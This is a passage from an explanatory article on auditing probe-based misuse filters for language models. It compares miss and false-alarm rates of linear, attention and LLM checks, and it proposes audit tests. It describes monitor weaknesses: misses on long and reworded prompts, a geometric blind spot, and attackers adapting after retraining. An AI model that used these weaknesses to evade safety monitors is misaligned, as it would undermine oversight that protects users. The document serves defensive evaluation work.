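| Filter | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, conversations |
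|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

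The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Training it on long prompts worked about as well as the selected probe's design but increased the compute needed for training 22-fold.

The miss rate of 99.1% may overstate the weakness of linear probes. On 12 public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for a linear classifier from earlier work. They suspect that their training settings suited larger probes better. However, an attention probe, which isn't linear, still missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts when it was trained without long prompts. For long inputs, how a probe combines tokens seems to matter more than whether it is linear.

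Google DeepMind's system can also use a language model as a second check. It passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running Flash. As in Anthropic's system, the threshold for passing a prompt has to be set low, because prompts that the probe passes don't get a second check.

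Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, not the model's responses, and focused on one kind of misuse. They also concede that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

### An audit procedure

A good model for an audit is the study by Kramár and colleagues, who trained on some kinds of prompts, set the threshold on a separate collection, and kept other kinds, including long prompts, for the final test. An auditor should also set the highest acceptable false-alarm rate in advance. Otherwise a filter can appear to improve just by flagging more, like the linear probe with the highest moving average in the table above. Cunningham and colleagues compared their filters at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

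| Test | Procedure | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Run the filter on recent harmless messages that played no part in training | False-alarm rate and its margin of error |
| Held-out categories | Leave one category of harm out of training at a time, then test on it | False-safe rate for each category |
| Paraphrases | Have people restate safe and unsafe examples without changing the meaning | Share of pairs for which the decision changes |
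| Languages | Have native speakers check translations and write local equivalents | Both error rates for each language |
| Long inputs | Test safe and unsafe content in short and long texts | Both error rates by length |
| New model versions | Rerun a labelled collection before each release | AUC, and both error rates at the old threshold |
| Authorised adversarial testing | Give vetted testers permission, a time budget and a private way to report failures | Serious failures per attempt and per hour |
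| Second check | Have a text classifier read the flagged items and a random sample of the others | Errors of each check, and errors they share |

Results for each language need to be reported separately. If a filter detects 95% of 1,000 unsafe English texts but only 20% of 50 unsafe Twi texts, the combined detection rate is still 91%. Small test sets also leave a lot of uncertainty. Even a filter that catches all 100 unsafe texts in a language's test set could have a false-safe rate of about 3% in that language.

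The errors can also show what to fix. If the AUC is still high but the false-alarm rate has changed, resetting the threshold may be enough. If the AUC has fallen but a newly trained linear probe restores it, the direction has moved. If the new linear probe also fails while a text classifier succeeds, the filter probably needs to use a different layer, a non-linear probe or the text itself.

Testing a filter on recorded attacks can't replace testing by people who adapt to its responses. In earlier work on monitors that use little compute, Anthropic advised readers not to take its results at face value until this kind of testing had been done. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving testers sample questions and grading criteria helped them submit more useful reports. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, so an audit should cover the whole system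 as users access it.

### How far linearity helps the defender

Retraining a linear filter takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues could train several probes at once on freshly computed hidden states. An operator can therefore retrain the filter for every model version, and for every language with enough labelled examples. Most of the effort goes into collecting and checking those examples. The operator needs them to detect a broken filter, which may still give high-confidence scores.

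Retraining the probe doesn't remove the blind spot, because any new direction also leaves 4,095 others that don't affect the score. More complex probes offer only limited protection. On attacks that a language model had reworded, Kramár and colleagues' averaging linear probe missed 48%, and the more complex probe they selected missed 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 21% but flagged more harmless security questions than either probe. A filter that starts with a linear probe can still add Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial terms later.

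Linearity probably helps the defender more than it hurts when the model is updated or the filter meets a new language, as long as someone reruns the labelled tests. It helps much less against people who adapt to the filter, because they can adapt again after each retraining. The two production reports better support adding a second check that reads the text.
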